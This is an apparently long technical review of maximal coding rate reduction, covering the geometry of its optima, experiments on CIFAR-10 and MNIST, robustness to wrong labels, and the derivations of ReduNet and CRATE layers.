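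The optimum fixes the relations between classes, but they carry little information. Every cat's feature vector is perpendicular to every dog's and every truck's, so the angles don't show that cats resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks. The optimum also determines which subspace a training sample lies in, but this only repeats the sample's label.

### How many dimensions a class gets

Buchanan and colleagues would like each subspace to have as many dimensions as the curved surface on which the images of its class lie. The feature space could then preserve every way in which apples differ, for example, and a second network could turn points in the apple subspace back into varied pictures of apples. The 2020 theorem yields subspaces with these dimensions only if someone already knows the dimensions and enters them as the limits d_j. Chan and colleagues concede that finding them can be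 very hard, and suggest choosing them by experiment. Classification accuracy gives little guidance, since it stayed between 92.2% and 92.7% when Yu and colleagues varied the number of components per class in their classifier from 10 to 50.

The penalised version has no such limits, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage of their analysis. Without them, however, the ranks of all classes at a global maximiser of the penalised objective add up to the number of dimensions or the number of samples, whichever is smaller. With 128 dimensions and at least as many samples, the ranks of ten classes would add up to 128 whether the images in each class vary in five ways or fifty.

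If there are fewer samples than dimensions, each sample gets its own direction, perpendicular to every other sample, including those in its own class. Two photographs of the same dog would be as far apart as a photograph of a dog and one of a truck. Practical training sets have many more samples than dimensions, and even the batches of 1,000 images in the main experiment exceed the 128 dimensions. But this case shows that classes are low-dimensional at a global optimum because there are too few dimensions or because someone imposes a limit.

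When classes are equal in size, the penalised objective does not determine how the dimensions are divided among them. Four classes of 50 samples in a 50-dimensional space reach the global maximum whether their ranks are 13, 13, 12 and 12 or 40, 10, 0 and 0. Requiring the squared feature lengths in each class to average one rules out the second division, because every feature in a class of rank 0 has length zero.

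### Classes of unequal size

When the classes differ in size, the penalised objective favours a bad division of dimensions among them. Wang and colleagues prove that, at a global maximiser, a class can have any dimensions only if every smaller class already has as many as it can use, which is at most one per sample. They note that the largest classes may therefore collapse to zero, and write that global optima "may not always correspond to the best representations".

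One of their test problems illustrates this, with 100 dimensions, four classes of 30, 70, 40 and 60 samples, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The table compares the ranks that gradient ascent found with those that their theorem implies for the global maximum. The second column gives how many nats each dimension adds to the penalised score, calculated from their formula for the singular values. The last column gives the best division of the dimensions if the squared lengths in each class must average one, among arrangements with perpendicular and evenly spread classes.

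| Samples in class | Score per dimension | Rank found by gradient ascent | Rank at the global maximum | Best rank with fixed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 | 24 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 27 | 40 | 23 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| 70 | 0.36 | 23 | 0 | 29 |

A dimension adds more to the objective in a small class because the compression term weights each class by its share of the data. Spreading out the class of 30 raises the within-class rate by less than spreading out the class of 70. Each new dimension also adds its own length, which is penalized at the same rate as the last, so the thirtieth dimension of a small class adds as much to the objective as the first. The class of 30 therefore gets 30 dimensions and the class of 40 gets 40. The class of 60 gets the remaining 30, and the class of 70 gets none, so all its features are zero and its samples are geometrically indistinguishable.

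In the two smallest classes, each sample now has a direction to itself, so these classes are no longer compressed at all.

Fixing the lengths prevents the collapse in two ways. First, the features of the largest class must have a total squared length of 70, so they cannot all be zero. Second, each class must divide a fixed total squared length among its dimensions, so each added dimension leaves less for the others and increases the objective by less than the one before. Once a small class has enough dimensions, adding one to a large class increases the objective more. This reverses the order, and the largest class now gets the most dimensions.

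Wang and colleagues respond to the problem of collapse by arguing that a local maximiser may be more useful in applications than the global one if it divides the dimensions more equally and still uses all of them. Gradient ascent found such a solution in this example. Its ranks add up to 100, and its score is 50.9 nats, compared with 55.9 for the global maximum. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the method in practice, but the solution they recommend scores lower on the objective than the one they reject, so something other than the objective has to explain the better outcome.

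The ranks in this solution also don't measure how varied each class is. The experiment started from 200 free vectors in four groups, with no images or other input data, so the ranks of 24, 27, 26 and 23 can only have come from the settings, the group sizes and the starting point of gradient ascent.

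## Whether trained networks reach this geometry and what can be read from it

Proofs that treat features as free variables do not establish what a real network learns. Researchers have trained standard networks with MCR² in place of cross-entropy and found that features from different classes end up nearly perpendicular. It is much less clear what the number of dimensions per class means, or whether single directions within a class mean anything.

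### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Yu and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and horses, with 5,000 training images per class. They took ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, and replaced its last layer with two new ones that output 128 numbers. They trained it to maximise ΔR on batches of 1,000 images with ε² = 0.5. After an initial phase, the rate of the whole set rose and the rate within classes fell, as intended.

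The cosine similarity between two features is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A map of the similarities between the features of training images, sorted by class, showed that features of different classes were almost perpendicular.

Yu and colleagues used the singular values to estimate that the features of each class span around a dozen dimensions and the whole set nearly 120. They also trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, and the features from its second-to-last layer spanned slightly more than ten dimensions in total, or about one per class, which is roughly what neural collapse would produce. The choice of loss therefore strongly affects the geometry.

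### Classifying by the nearest subspace

MCR² produces features but no class scores, so Yu and colleagues added a simple classifier afterwards. It works as follows:

1. For each class j, average the features of its training images to get a mean μ_j.
2. Find the first r principal components of the class and collect them in a table U_j.
3. For a new image with feature z, subtract μ_j and remove the part that lies along the components in U_j.
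4. Compute the squared length of what remains, ‖(I − U_jU_jᵀ)(z − μ_j)‖², and choose the class for which it is smallest.

Suppose that the features of dog images lie on the floor of a room and those of cat images along a vertical edge, both with mean zero, and that a new image has the feature (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Removing the part on the floor leaves (0, 0, 0.48), with a squared length of 0.23, and removing the part along the edge leaves (0.6, 0.64, 0), with a squared length of 0.77. The label is "dog" because the first remainder is smaller, and a reader can see from the two squared lengths how close the decision was.

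With r = 30 components per class, the classifier labelled 92.2% of test images correctly, so most new images land near the right class. But this accuracy is weak evidence of orthogonality. Ten 30-dimensional subspaces would need 300 dimensions to be mutually perpendicular, and the feature space has only 128, so the classifier's subspaces can't all be perpendicular to each other.

The result also depended on the training settings. Accuracy fell to 82.3% with batches of 500 images and rose to 93.0% with batches of 2,000. With 512 output dimensions, it was 88.6% for batches of 1,000 and 92.5% for batches of 2,000. Small batches probably lower accuracy because training estimates both coding rates from the current batch, and a batch of 500 has only about 50 images per class.

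### How close networks come to the optimum

In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how far the objective was from its maximum, which a similarity map can't show. They could do this because their theorem gives a formula for the maximum of the penalised objective. They trained fully connected networks on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of images per class. They also recorded the largest overlap between class subspaces, which is the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one class and a direction in another. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for subspaces that share a direction.

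| Training images | Classes | Objective achieved | Optimal value | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from MNIST | 4 | 37.38 | 37.38 | 0.000006 |
| 1,500 from MNIST | 6 | 38.96 | 38.96 | 0.000004 |
| 2,000 from MNIST | 8 | 38.48 | 38.48 | 0.011 |
| 2,500 from MNIST | 10 | 37.41 | 37.41 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 4 | 215.61 | 215.61 | 0.004 |

Even the largest overlap here, 0.011, corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees. On these training images, the networks reached the geometry the theorem describes.

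The task was easy for networks of this size. The CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million weights, and it was trained on 1,000 images with 128 features each. That is 128,000 feature values, or about a hundred weights per value. With the full training set of 50,000 images, there would be about two weights per value. Wang and colleagues also computed the objective and the overlap on the training images, so their table doesn't show how either would turn out on new images.

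Wang and colleagues' October 2026 paper adds two experiments on real images. In the first, they trained three-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using all the images in every step. Training wandered at first and then converged quickly, after about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 1,600 on CIFAR-10. This fits their theorem about fast convergence near a maximiser, although the theorem concerns free features.

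The second experiment used ordinary batches on MNIST and compared three optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. Wang and colleagues tracked the objective and the test accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the features. With the optimiser AdamW, the objective rose from nearly zero to 13.26 in 1,000 steps, and accuracy rose from 84.85% to 98.65%. The 84.85% was measured on the untrained network, so a linear classifier could identify most digits before any MCR² training.

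A higher objective did not always come with better features. At step 600, RMSProp had the highest objective of the three optimisers, 11.82 against 11.67 for AdamW, but the lowest accuracy, 96.10% against 98.30%. The average features of different classes also became closer to perpendicular during training. This is weaker than having orthogonal subspaces, because two classes with perpendicular averages can still share other directions. Wang and colleagues call the agreement between objective and geometry "limited".

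### What the dimension of a class measures

The width of the output is enough to explain why each class occupies around a dozen dimensions. Dividing 128 output dimensions among ten classes gives 12.8 each, and the objective rewards the network for using all of them. We therefore can't conclude from this measurement that pictures of birds, for example, differ in about twelve independent ways.

The 2024 MNIST results support this explanation. In those experiments, each dimension in use adds about 1.17 to the objective, so a network that matches the optimum to two decimals must be using all 32 of its output dimensions. That is an average of eight dimensions per class with four classes of digits and 3.2 with ten, although the variety of handwriting within each digit is the same.

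A direct test would be to train the CIFAR-10 network at several output widths and compare the class dimensions. Yu and colleagues trained it with 64, 256 and 512 outputs but reported only the accuracy. With 64 outputs, perpendicular classes can average at most 6.4 dimensions each, yet accuracy was 92.21%, the same as with 128. If classes used twice as many dimensions at the larger width, the extra dimensions did not improve accuracy.

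The group partly conceded the point in *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* (Dai et al., 2021), which added a second network that turns features back into images. They warn that in too wide a feature space, maximising ΔR "may over-estimate the dimension of each class", so a suitable width has to be chosen beforehand. Yet they also write that their experiments show each CIFAR-10 class has an intrinsic dimension of less than a dozen, a figure they obtained with 128 outputs and ten classes. When they widened the features to 512 dimensions, the decoded images improved markedly, which suggests that the narrower features had left out some of the variation.

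### Training with wrong labels

Yu and colleagues expected MCR² to tolerate wrong labels better than cross-entropy does. To test this, they mislabeled a random share of the training images and measured accuracy on test images.

| Share of labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | MCR² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.91% | 91.16% |
| 20% | 86.12% | 89.70% |
| 30% | 79.15% | 88.18% |
| 40% | 72.45% | 86.66% |
| 50% | 60.37% | 84.30% |

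The MCR² result at 50% hardly depended on the coding precision, staying between 83.7% and 84.5% for three values of ε².

The comparison with cross-entropy is less reliable. Yu and colleagues write that both methods used the same training parameters, but their appendix lists a learning rate of 0.1 for cross-entropy and 0.01 for MCR². The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, matters more when labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that the best learning rate for a small network on CIFAR-10 fell as the share of wrong labels rose, and that larger batches also reduced the harm from wrong labels. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore come from the training settings. Chan and colleagues present the same comparison in the ReduNet paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

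*Semantic Communications for Image Recovery and Classification* (2023) describes a system that encodes images for transmission and also classifies them. When some labels were wrong, training the system with rate reduction gave higher accuracy than training it with cross-entropy, especially when many were wrong. This gives some support for the direction of the effect in a second setting, but the estimate of its size on CIFAR-10 still comes from the 2020 comparison.

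Nobody has fully explained this robustness to wrong labels, and Yu and colleagues list it as an open question. *ERASE* (2023), which applies the objective to noisy labels on graphs, points out that the expansion term does not use the labels, so errors can enter only through the compression term. It argues that the compression term also stays accurate, but the argument requires that the errors shift the features only slightly. Since the optimum of MCR² is equally good for any labels, the robustness must come partly from the network. It seems to be harder to train the network to group a truck mislabelled as a cat with the cats than to leave it near the other trucks.

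### Grouping images without labels

Yu and colleagues also trained without class labels. They took 20 images at a time, made 50 altered versions of each by cropping, flipping and recolouring, and treated the versions of one image as a class. They then used a standard algorithm to cluster the features of the CIFAR-10 images. Clustering accuracy is the share of images whose cluster matches their true class, when clusters are paired with classes to make that share as large as possible.

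Maximising ΔR itself gave 57.0%. The rate of the whole set expanded quickly and training got stuck. This version of the objective separates every image from every other, including one cat from another. If photographs of cats still end up near each other, the similarity must come from the network or the alterations, since the objective pushes them apart.

The better-known figure of 68.4% came from a modified objective. Yu and colleagues multiplied the features' contribution inside the expansion term by 20 and divided the logarithm by 20. This leaves the pull towards expansion unchanged for tightly packed features but makes it weaken much sooner as they spread. Training with it first compressed the features and then expanded them gradually. The theorems about the optima of ΔR do not cover this modified objective. The best earlier method in their comparison had reached 62.3%. On two other image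 sets, the lead was smaller, at two points on CIFAR-100 and one point on STL-10.

Later methods have far surpassed this result. *Image Clustering via the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2023) added pretrained models, and *Graph Cut-guided Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Learning Image Embedding and Clustering* (2024) reports 92.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.0% and 86.3% for two earlier rate-reduction methods.

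Much of the progress since 2020 must come from better starting features. The simple k-means algorithm reached 22.9% on raw pixels in the 2020 comparison but 71.6% in the 2024 one, which is more than the best MCR² result of 2020. SPICE, the strongest competitor that does not use rate reduction, reached 91.8%, one point below the new method. Rate reduction is therefore competitive for clustering, but the 2024 scores do not show that it finds categories that other methods miss.

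### Whether directions within a class have meanings

A class subspace would be more informative if its directions corresponded to properties such as pose or colour. In the appendix to the 2020 paper, Yu and colleagues looked for such properties in the classes "bird" and "ship". They computed the ten leading principal components of each class and displayed the ten training images whose features aligned best with each component. They observed that images for the same component shared shapes, textures and styles, and differed clearly from those for other components. They also took the best-aligned image for each component in all ten classes, and judged these sets to be more diverse and representative than a random selection.

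These were the researchers' own impressions of ten images out of 5,000, chosen because they lay at the extremes. The rows might also have looked coherent for directions with no special status. Any two features within 26 degrees of the same direction are within 52 degrees of each other. So if a network gives similar features to similar-looking images, the images closest to almost any direction will resemble one another.

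Yu and colleagues also ignored the sign of the alignment, so images from opposite ends of a component could appear in the same row. If a component ran from small birds to large ones, its row could contain both.

A fairer test would also build rows of images in the same way from random perpendicular axes within the same class subspace, and have people rate all the rows without knowing which were which. This control matters because the exact optimum has no preferred axes within a class.

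Closed-loop transcription, the method of Dai and colleagues, allows a stronger test because one can change a feature and look at the resulting image. An encoder turns images into features, and a decoder turns features into images. No simple formula measures how different two photographs look, so the encoder also processes the decoded image, and ΔR measures the distance between the original features and the new ones. Training adjusts the encoder to increase this distance and the decoder to reduce it, so the decoder can succeed only by producing images that the encoder cannot distinguish from the originals. *Unsupervised Learning of Structured Representations via Closed-Loop Transcription* (2022) later extended the method to training without labels.

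On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues picked the five training images closest to each of the four leading components of a class, much as in the earlier rows of images, and displayed the decoder's reconstructions of them. They write that the results "clearly demonstrate" that the components separate visual attributes. But this doesn't vary one component while holding the others fixed, and it has the same selection problem as before. The nearest-subspace classifier reached about 80.7% on these features, well below the 92.2% reported in 2020, though with a different encoder.

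Dai and colleagues did move along single components with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Along three of them, the decoded faces gained or lost a hat, changed hair colour, or gained or lost glasses. This is the best evidence in either paper that a direction can have a recognisable effect. But they chose the three by hand, the 9th, 19th and 23rd of 128, so the examples don't show how many of the other 125 have a recognisable effect, or whether the hat component also changes the face underneath. CelebA's labels for hats, glasses and hair colour could be used to measure both. The model also treated all faces as a single class, so the result doesn't involve perpendicular class subspaces.

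Dai and colleagues tested MNIST digits that varied in known ways. They left each digit unchanged, enlarged it, shrank it, or rotated it 45 degrees to the left or right. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, they displayed a row of reconstructions for each of the eight leading components, using the images closest to that component. Each row showed mostly one kind of alteration, and every major kind appeared in some row. This check is useful but easy, because the five versions form separate groups with very different pixels. Continuous variations such as hair length or lighting would be harder to isolate. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report ratings by outside judges or a comparison with random directions.

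Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their results "go beyond the guarantees" of the theory and call the separation of attributes an open problem. They suggest that the best distribution within each class may be Gaussian. A Gaussian would not explain the hat direction, because a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions has no preferred axes either. If the direction is more than a lucky choice, the explanation must involve the images, the architecture, the closed loop or incomplete optimisation.

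The same gap affects more recent work. Tian, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2026), in *Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, consider closed-loop transcription impractical for devices that hold little data. They train a separate encoder on each device with MCR² and require the devices to agree on the average products of feature entries, Z_jZ_jᵀ/m_j, for every class. They expect the features to be "more interpretable and controllable". Agreement on these averages gives "dog" the same subspace on every device, but a direction in that subspace could still represent long hair on one device and dogs photographed outdoors on another.

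## ReduNet and layers computed from the objective

Training an ordinary network on MCR² can give its features a known geometry, but it doesn't show what any single layer contributes. In *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction*, Chan, Yu and colleagues (2020) therefore started from the objective and derived layers that would increase it. A formula gives the weights of the resulting network, ReduNet, so building it doesn't require backpropagation, the standard method of training all layers together by passing errors back from the output.

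### One layer for each step

ReduNet is built by unrolled optimisation, which turns each step of an algorithm into a layer. Suppose we want the number z that maximises −(z − 3)². Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.25 replaces z with 0.5z + 1.5 at every step, so three steps from 0 give 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The same calculation is a three-layer network in which every layer has a weight of 0.5 and an offset of 1.5. The network needs no training, and we know that each layer's purpose is to increase the objective.

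In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun unrolled an algorithm for sparse coding, which describes a signal as a combination of a few elements from a fixed collection. They then trained the unrolled network's weights to improve its codes, whereas ReduNet in its basic form keeps the weights that the formula gives.

### Deriving the layer

ReduNet applies gradient ascent to ΔR, the coding rate of all features minus the average rate within classes. Let Z hold all m training features and Z_j the m_j features of class j, and write α = d/(mε²) and α_j = d/(m_jε²). Differentiating the two rates gives one matrix for the whole set and one for each class:

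E = α (I + α Z Zᵀ)⁻¹ and C_j = α_j (I + α_j Z_j Z_jᵀ)⁻¹.

E is the expansion operator and C_j is the compression operator of class j. For a feature z that belongs to class j, the gradient is E z − (m_j/m) C_j z. A layer multiplies this by a step size η, adds the result to z, and rescales the sum to length one. The next layer computes new operators from the updated features.

The two parts of the gradient nearly cancel, but only in some directions. Along a principal axis shared by the class and the whole dataset, the layer lengthens the feature if the class extends further than the dataset does, and shortens it if the class extends less far.

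For example, suppose 20 dog features lie along a horizontal line and 20 cat features along a vertical line, with d/ε² = 4 and η = 1. Another dog photograph has the feature (0.96, 0.28), which is 16.3 degrees off the dog line. The expansion operator adds (0.032, 0.009), and the compression operator for dogs, weighted by one half, removes (0.019, 0.028). After rescaling, the feature is (0.966, 0.259), which is 15.0 degrees off the line. It takes 35 such layers to bring the feature within one degree of the line.

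### What the operators measure

Chan and colleagues interpret each operator as giving a residual from ridge regression, which approximates z by a combination of training features while penalizing large coefficients. E z is α times the residual, the difference between z and this approximation. C_j z is the corresponding residual when only the features of class j are used. A layer therefore moves a feature towards the part of it that the training features as a whole do not reproduce, and away from the part that the features of its own class do not reproduce.

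The ReduNet paper describes the operators as approximate projections. An exact projection would remove everything inside the span of the data and keep everything outside it. The paper says the approximation holds when there are enough samples, but the number of samples cancels in the formula, so the quality of the approximation depends on the coding precision ε instead. In the example, the dog operator keeps a fifth as much along the dog line as across it. With ε = 0.1, the value in most ReduNet experiments, it would keep about 1/200 as much.

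### Estimating the class of a new image

The gradient requires the class of each feature, which is available for training images but not for new ones. ReduNet estimates it from the residuals. If class j can account for z, then C_j z is short, so the network gives class j the weight

π_j = exp(−κ‖C_j z‖) / Σᵢ exp(−κ‖C_i z‖).

This is the softmax function applied to the negative residual lengths, and a larger κ gives more of the weight to the class with the smallest residual. The layer then subtracts the compression terms of all the classes, each multiplied by its weight. In the example, the residual of the dog photograph is 0.068 for dogs and 0.192 for cats. With κ = 5, the weight for "dog" is only 0.65, and the layer turns the feature by 0.4 degrees instead of 1.2. With κ = 50, the weight is 0.998, and the step is almost the same as with the true label.

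A wrong early estimate is worse than an uncertain one because later layers reinforce it rather than correct it. If the feature of a dog photograph starts 50 degrees from the dog line, it is closer to the cat line, and every layer moves it further towards that line.

The claim that each layer is a gradient step therefore needs qualification. Chan and colleagues state that the layer gives the exact gradient on training samples, because their classes are known. But their printed algorithm uses the softmax estimate for training samples too, so the labels enter only through the operators. A new image has no exact gradient to approximate, because ΔR is a property of a labelled set that doesn't include it. The layer moves the image roughly as it would have moved a training feature at the same place. In their 2023 paper on CRATE, Yu and colleagues more carefully call a ReduNet layer an "approximate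 gradient ascent step".

### How convolutions arise

Moving a digit within an image doesn't change which digit it is. To build this into ReduNet, Chan and colleagues put every shifted copy of a training image in the same class as the original. The shifts are circular, so values that move off one side reappear on the other. For example, the shifted copies of a signal (a, b, c) are (c, a, b) and (b, c, a).

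A matrix whose columns are all the circular shifts of one signal is called circulant. Sums, products and inverses of circulant matrices are also circulant, and the formulas for E and C_j use only these operations. Multiplying a vector by a circulant matrix slides one list of weights along the vector, which is a convolution. The operators of every layer are therefore convolutions, even though nobody chose a convolutional architecture. Each filter can be as long as the whole signal, whereas the filters in most image networks are a few pixels wide. Using Fourier transforms reduces the computation needed for the matrix inversions by a factor of about 600,000 for an image of 784 pixels.

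However, shift invariance creates a problem for subspaces. Shifting an image with a single bright pixel can move that pixel to any position, so combinations of the shifted copies can produce any image. Each class then spans the whole space, and ΔR cannot separate the classes. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues first pass the image through several filters and set weak or negative responses to zero. This works if images of each class consist of a few characteristic parts, so that different classes activate different filters.

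They describe this first stage as a necessary consequence of the objective. Their argument shows that a stage of this kind is needed, but it doesn't determine the filters. In the experiments, they used random filters and chose the number by hand, so the first operation a convolutional ReduNet applies to an image isn't derived from ΔR.

### Experiments with ReduNet

Chan and colleagues ran their simplest tests on artificial points. In one, they drew 500 points from each of three clusters on a sphere and built a network of 2,000 layers. The clusters became tight and perpendicular, and new points from the same distributions joined the right ones. They write that a couple of hundred layers would have been enough. In another test, with more than two clusters on a circle, the network merged two that lay along the same line. This was correct under the objective, because ΔR does not distinguish between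 opposite ends of a line, but it would be an error for a classifier.

The 2020 paper also tested invariance to rotation and shifts on the handwritten digits 0 and 1. The network for rotation had 3,500 layers and was built from 2,000 training images, while the one for shifts had 2,000 layers and was built from 1,000 images.

| Test images | Basic ReduNet | Invariant ReduNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation test, original images | 98.3% | 99.6% |
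| Rotation test, rotated copies | 70.7% | 99.3% |
| Shift test, original images | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Shift test, shifted copies | 54.0% | 90.9% |

Guessing between two equally common digits would give 50% accuracy, so the basic network was almost useless on shifted images, while the invariant version worked far better. This is good evidence that the derivation produces a property its designers chose in advance, although telling 0 from 1 is about the easiest task in image recognition. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that needing thousands of layers means each layer's efficiency is "not so high". They suggested faster optimisation methods, which would add connections that skip layers.

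The longer 2021 paper used all ten digits and far fewer layers. Its networks of 25 and 40 layers, built from only ten images per digit, mapped the training images and their shifted or rotated copies to nearly orthogonal subspaces. ΔR rose from layer to layer on both training and test images.

Chan and colleagues then compared three versions of a 30-layer network on the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| How the weights were set | Accuracy |
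|---|---|
| Computed from the formula | 89.8% |
| Random start, then backpropagation | 93.2% |
| Computed from the formula, then backpropagation | 97.8% |

The formula gives backpropagation a useful starting point, improving its result by 4.6 points. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether the formula could replace training, because the computed network used 500 images, while backpropagation used all 60,000 training images and an additional output layer.

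Backpropagation also minimised cross-entropy. After it changed the weights, they no longer equalled the expressions for E and C_j, so the layers were no longer steps on ΔR by construction. The white-box derivation therefore no longer applies to the most accurate of the three networks. That network's 97.8% accuracy is still below the 98.65% that Wang and colleagues reached with an ordinary network trained on MCR².

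Chan and colleagues expected the basic method to work when each class is already close to a subspace or a Gaussian, and noted that real image classes are much more complicated. In 2023, the same group (Yu and colleagues) wrote that direct implementations of ReduNet "have not yet generated competitive practical performance" on real data at scale, and gave this as a reason for developing CRATE.

### A version with a better coding rate

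The adaptive regularised ReduNet (AR-ReduNet) of Huang and colleagues uses their corrected coding rate. At every layer, it searches for the right multiple of the identity matrix for the whole set and for each class. It uses the true labels to build the network and the softmax estimate only for test images, with κ = 500.

They tested networks of 1,000 layers on the full MNIST data after reducing the images to their leading principal components. AR-ReduNet was more accurate than ReduNet at the same precision. With 87 components, its accuracy at ε² = 0.3 exceeded ReduNet's at every precision they tried, so the advantage doesn't come from a badly chosen ε for ReduNet. AR-ReduNet's features for similar digits, such as 4 and 9, also overlapped less. Reducing the images to fewer components eventually lowered accuracy because it discarded useful information.

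With this improvement, the layers follow the objective less closely. The multiples depend on the features, but Huang and colleagues treat them as constants when they compute the gradient, so each layer takes a gradient step on a slightly different objective from the corrected ΔR. AR-ReduNet is also still hard to scale, because the computation needed to construct it grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. This is why the images had to be reduced first, from 784 pixels to 261 components, which cut the computation by a factor of about 27.

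### What a user can inspect

Every entry of E and C_j has a formula, but this doesn't make it possible to interpret the network weight by weight, because each entry depends on the whole training set and there are so many entries. The first layer's operators are computed from all the training images, and the hundredth layer's from those images as transformed by the previous 99 layers. Replacing one training image therefore changes the weights of every layer, at least slightly. With 261 dimensions, ten classes and 1,000 layers, the operators have about 750 million entries, of which roughly half are repeats because the matrices are symmetric.

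Some summaries are easier to read. A plot of an image's residual for each class across the layers shows when the predicted label stopped changing and which other class was the closest alternative. The ridge regression also gives every training image a coefficient, so one could list the images that contribute most to reconstructing a new image. An ordinary network has no built-in quantities with these meanings. Chan and colleagues did not test whether such displays help people predict the network's mistakes.

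Even a perfect account of the layers would not identify what in the image mattered. The derivation shows how the network uses whatever labels and training data it is given. As with the optimum, labeling the images by whether their file numbers are odd or even would change neither the formulas nor the interpretation of each layer.

In a basic ReduNet that works directly on pixels, the first estimate of an image's class depends on how well combinations of each class's training images can rebuild that image. This explains the estimate, but only in terms of the image as a whole. If all the training photographs of landbirds show land, as in the earlier example, a duck on a lawn may be easier to rebuild from them because the lawn fills most of the picture. The user would see a small landbird residual in the first layer and a smaller one in each later layer, but nothing would show that the lawn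 was responsible.

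## CRATE and whether its layers do what their derivation says

ReduNet had not scaled to large image collections, so in 2023 Yu and colleagues introduced CRATE, which closely resembles the vision transformer (ViT), a standard image network. They still derived the form of each layer as an optimisation step, but they trained the weights by backpropagation. Whether a layer improves the objective therefore depends on how accurate the derivation's approximations are and on what training does to the weights.

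### Tokens and attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The network adds one more token, and a linear classifier predicts the label from that token's final value.

Each layer of a transformer has two blocks. In the first, attention, tokens exchange information. The block compares each token with every token in the image, converts the similarities into weights with the softmax function, and computes a weighted average of the tokens. For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 to three patches give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices for the comparison (the query and key matrices) and for the vectors it averages (the value matrix). An output matrix combines the heads' results, and a skip connection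 adds the original token. The second block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately.

### An objective without class labels

The tokens of a single image have no class labels, so Yu and colleagues replaced the classes in MCR² with K learned subspaces. Their objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀.

Z now holds the N tokens of one image, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in it. Each subspace has p dimensions and a matrix Uₖ whose columns are perpendicular directions in it. Writing Yₖ = UₖᵀZ for the tokens' coordinates in subspace k, the compression term is

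Rᶜ(Z; U) = Σₖ ½ log det( I + γ YₖᵀYₖ ), with γ = p/(Nε²).

Every token here has coordinates in all K subspaces rather than belonging to a particular one. The compression term is low if most of those coordinates are small.

The sparsity term ‖Z‖₀, unlike the coding rates, usually changes when the feature space is rotated, so the new objective favors subspaces that line up with the axes.

The subspaces are network weights, and each layer has its own set, so the objective differs slightly from layer to layer. Training adjusts the subspaces to minimise cross-entropy on the image labels and doesn't use sparse rate reduction. Yu and colleagues describe this as a separation between "optimization" in the forward pass, when an image goes through the layers, and "learning" in the backward pass.

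### The attention block as a compression step

Each CRATE layer first tries to lower Rᶜ and then deals with the other two terms. The gradient of the compression term is

γ Σₖ Uₖ Yₖ (I + γ YₖᵀYₖ)⁻¹.

Computing it exactly requires a matrix inverse for every subspace in every layer. Yu and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

1. They replace the inverse (I + A)⁻¹ with I − A, the first two terms of a series. This is accurate only if A is small. The gradient becomes γ Σₖ UₖYₖ − γ² Σₖ UₖYₖ(YₖᵀYₖ).
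2. The table YₖᵀYₖ holds the similarity of every pair of tokens within subspace k. They apply the softmax to it, so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own subspace.
3. They assume that the subspaces together fill the space and are nearly perpendicular, so that Σₖ UₖYₖ is about equal to Z.

A descent step of size κ then gives

(1 − κγ) Z + κγ² Σₖ UₖYₖ softmax(YₖᵀYₖ).

The sum is an attention operation with one head per subspace. Up to a constant factor, it is what Yu and colleagues call multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA). An MSSA head uses the single matrix Uₖᵀ in place of a standard head's separate query, key and value matrices, and maps the result back with Uₖ.

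The layer Yu and colleagues built differs from this formula in two ways. It computes Z + MSSA(Z), so the skip connection has a weight of one instead of 1 − κγ. The implementation also replaces the output matrices Uₖ with a freely trained matrix W, a change they say they made for simplicity.

A second derivation starts from denoising. Suppose a single token lies on one of the subspaces and has a little random noise added to it. The best estimate of the clean token is approximately a weighted sum of the noisy token's projections onto the subspaces, which resembles attention with one token. The estimate replaces the noisy token, so this derivation doesn't produce a full-strength skip connection either.

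### The MLP as a sparse-coding step

The second half of the layer should raise R(Z) and reduce the number of nonzero entries. Yu and colleagues introduce a square matrix D, called a dictionary, and look for sparse tokens that reproduce the attention output when multiplied by D. If the columns of D are nearly perpendicular, multiplying by D hardly changes the coding rate. The sparse tokens then have about the same R as the attention output, so this step doesn't raise R(Z).

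Finding the sparsest solution is hard, so the block takes one step of the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), a standard method for sparse coding:

Z_new = ReLU( Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ ).

The middle term corrects the error in reproducing Z. Subtracting ηλ makes small positive entries negative, and ReLU sets all negative entries to zero. If D is the identity matrix and ηλ = 0.1, the token (0.8, 0.05, −0.3) becomes (0.7, 0, 0).

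An ordinary MLP usually expands each token to four times its length with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result to the original length with a second matrix. The ISTA block uses the same square matrix twice. For tokens of length d, a standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, while a CRATE layer has about 3d², including the free output matrix.

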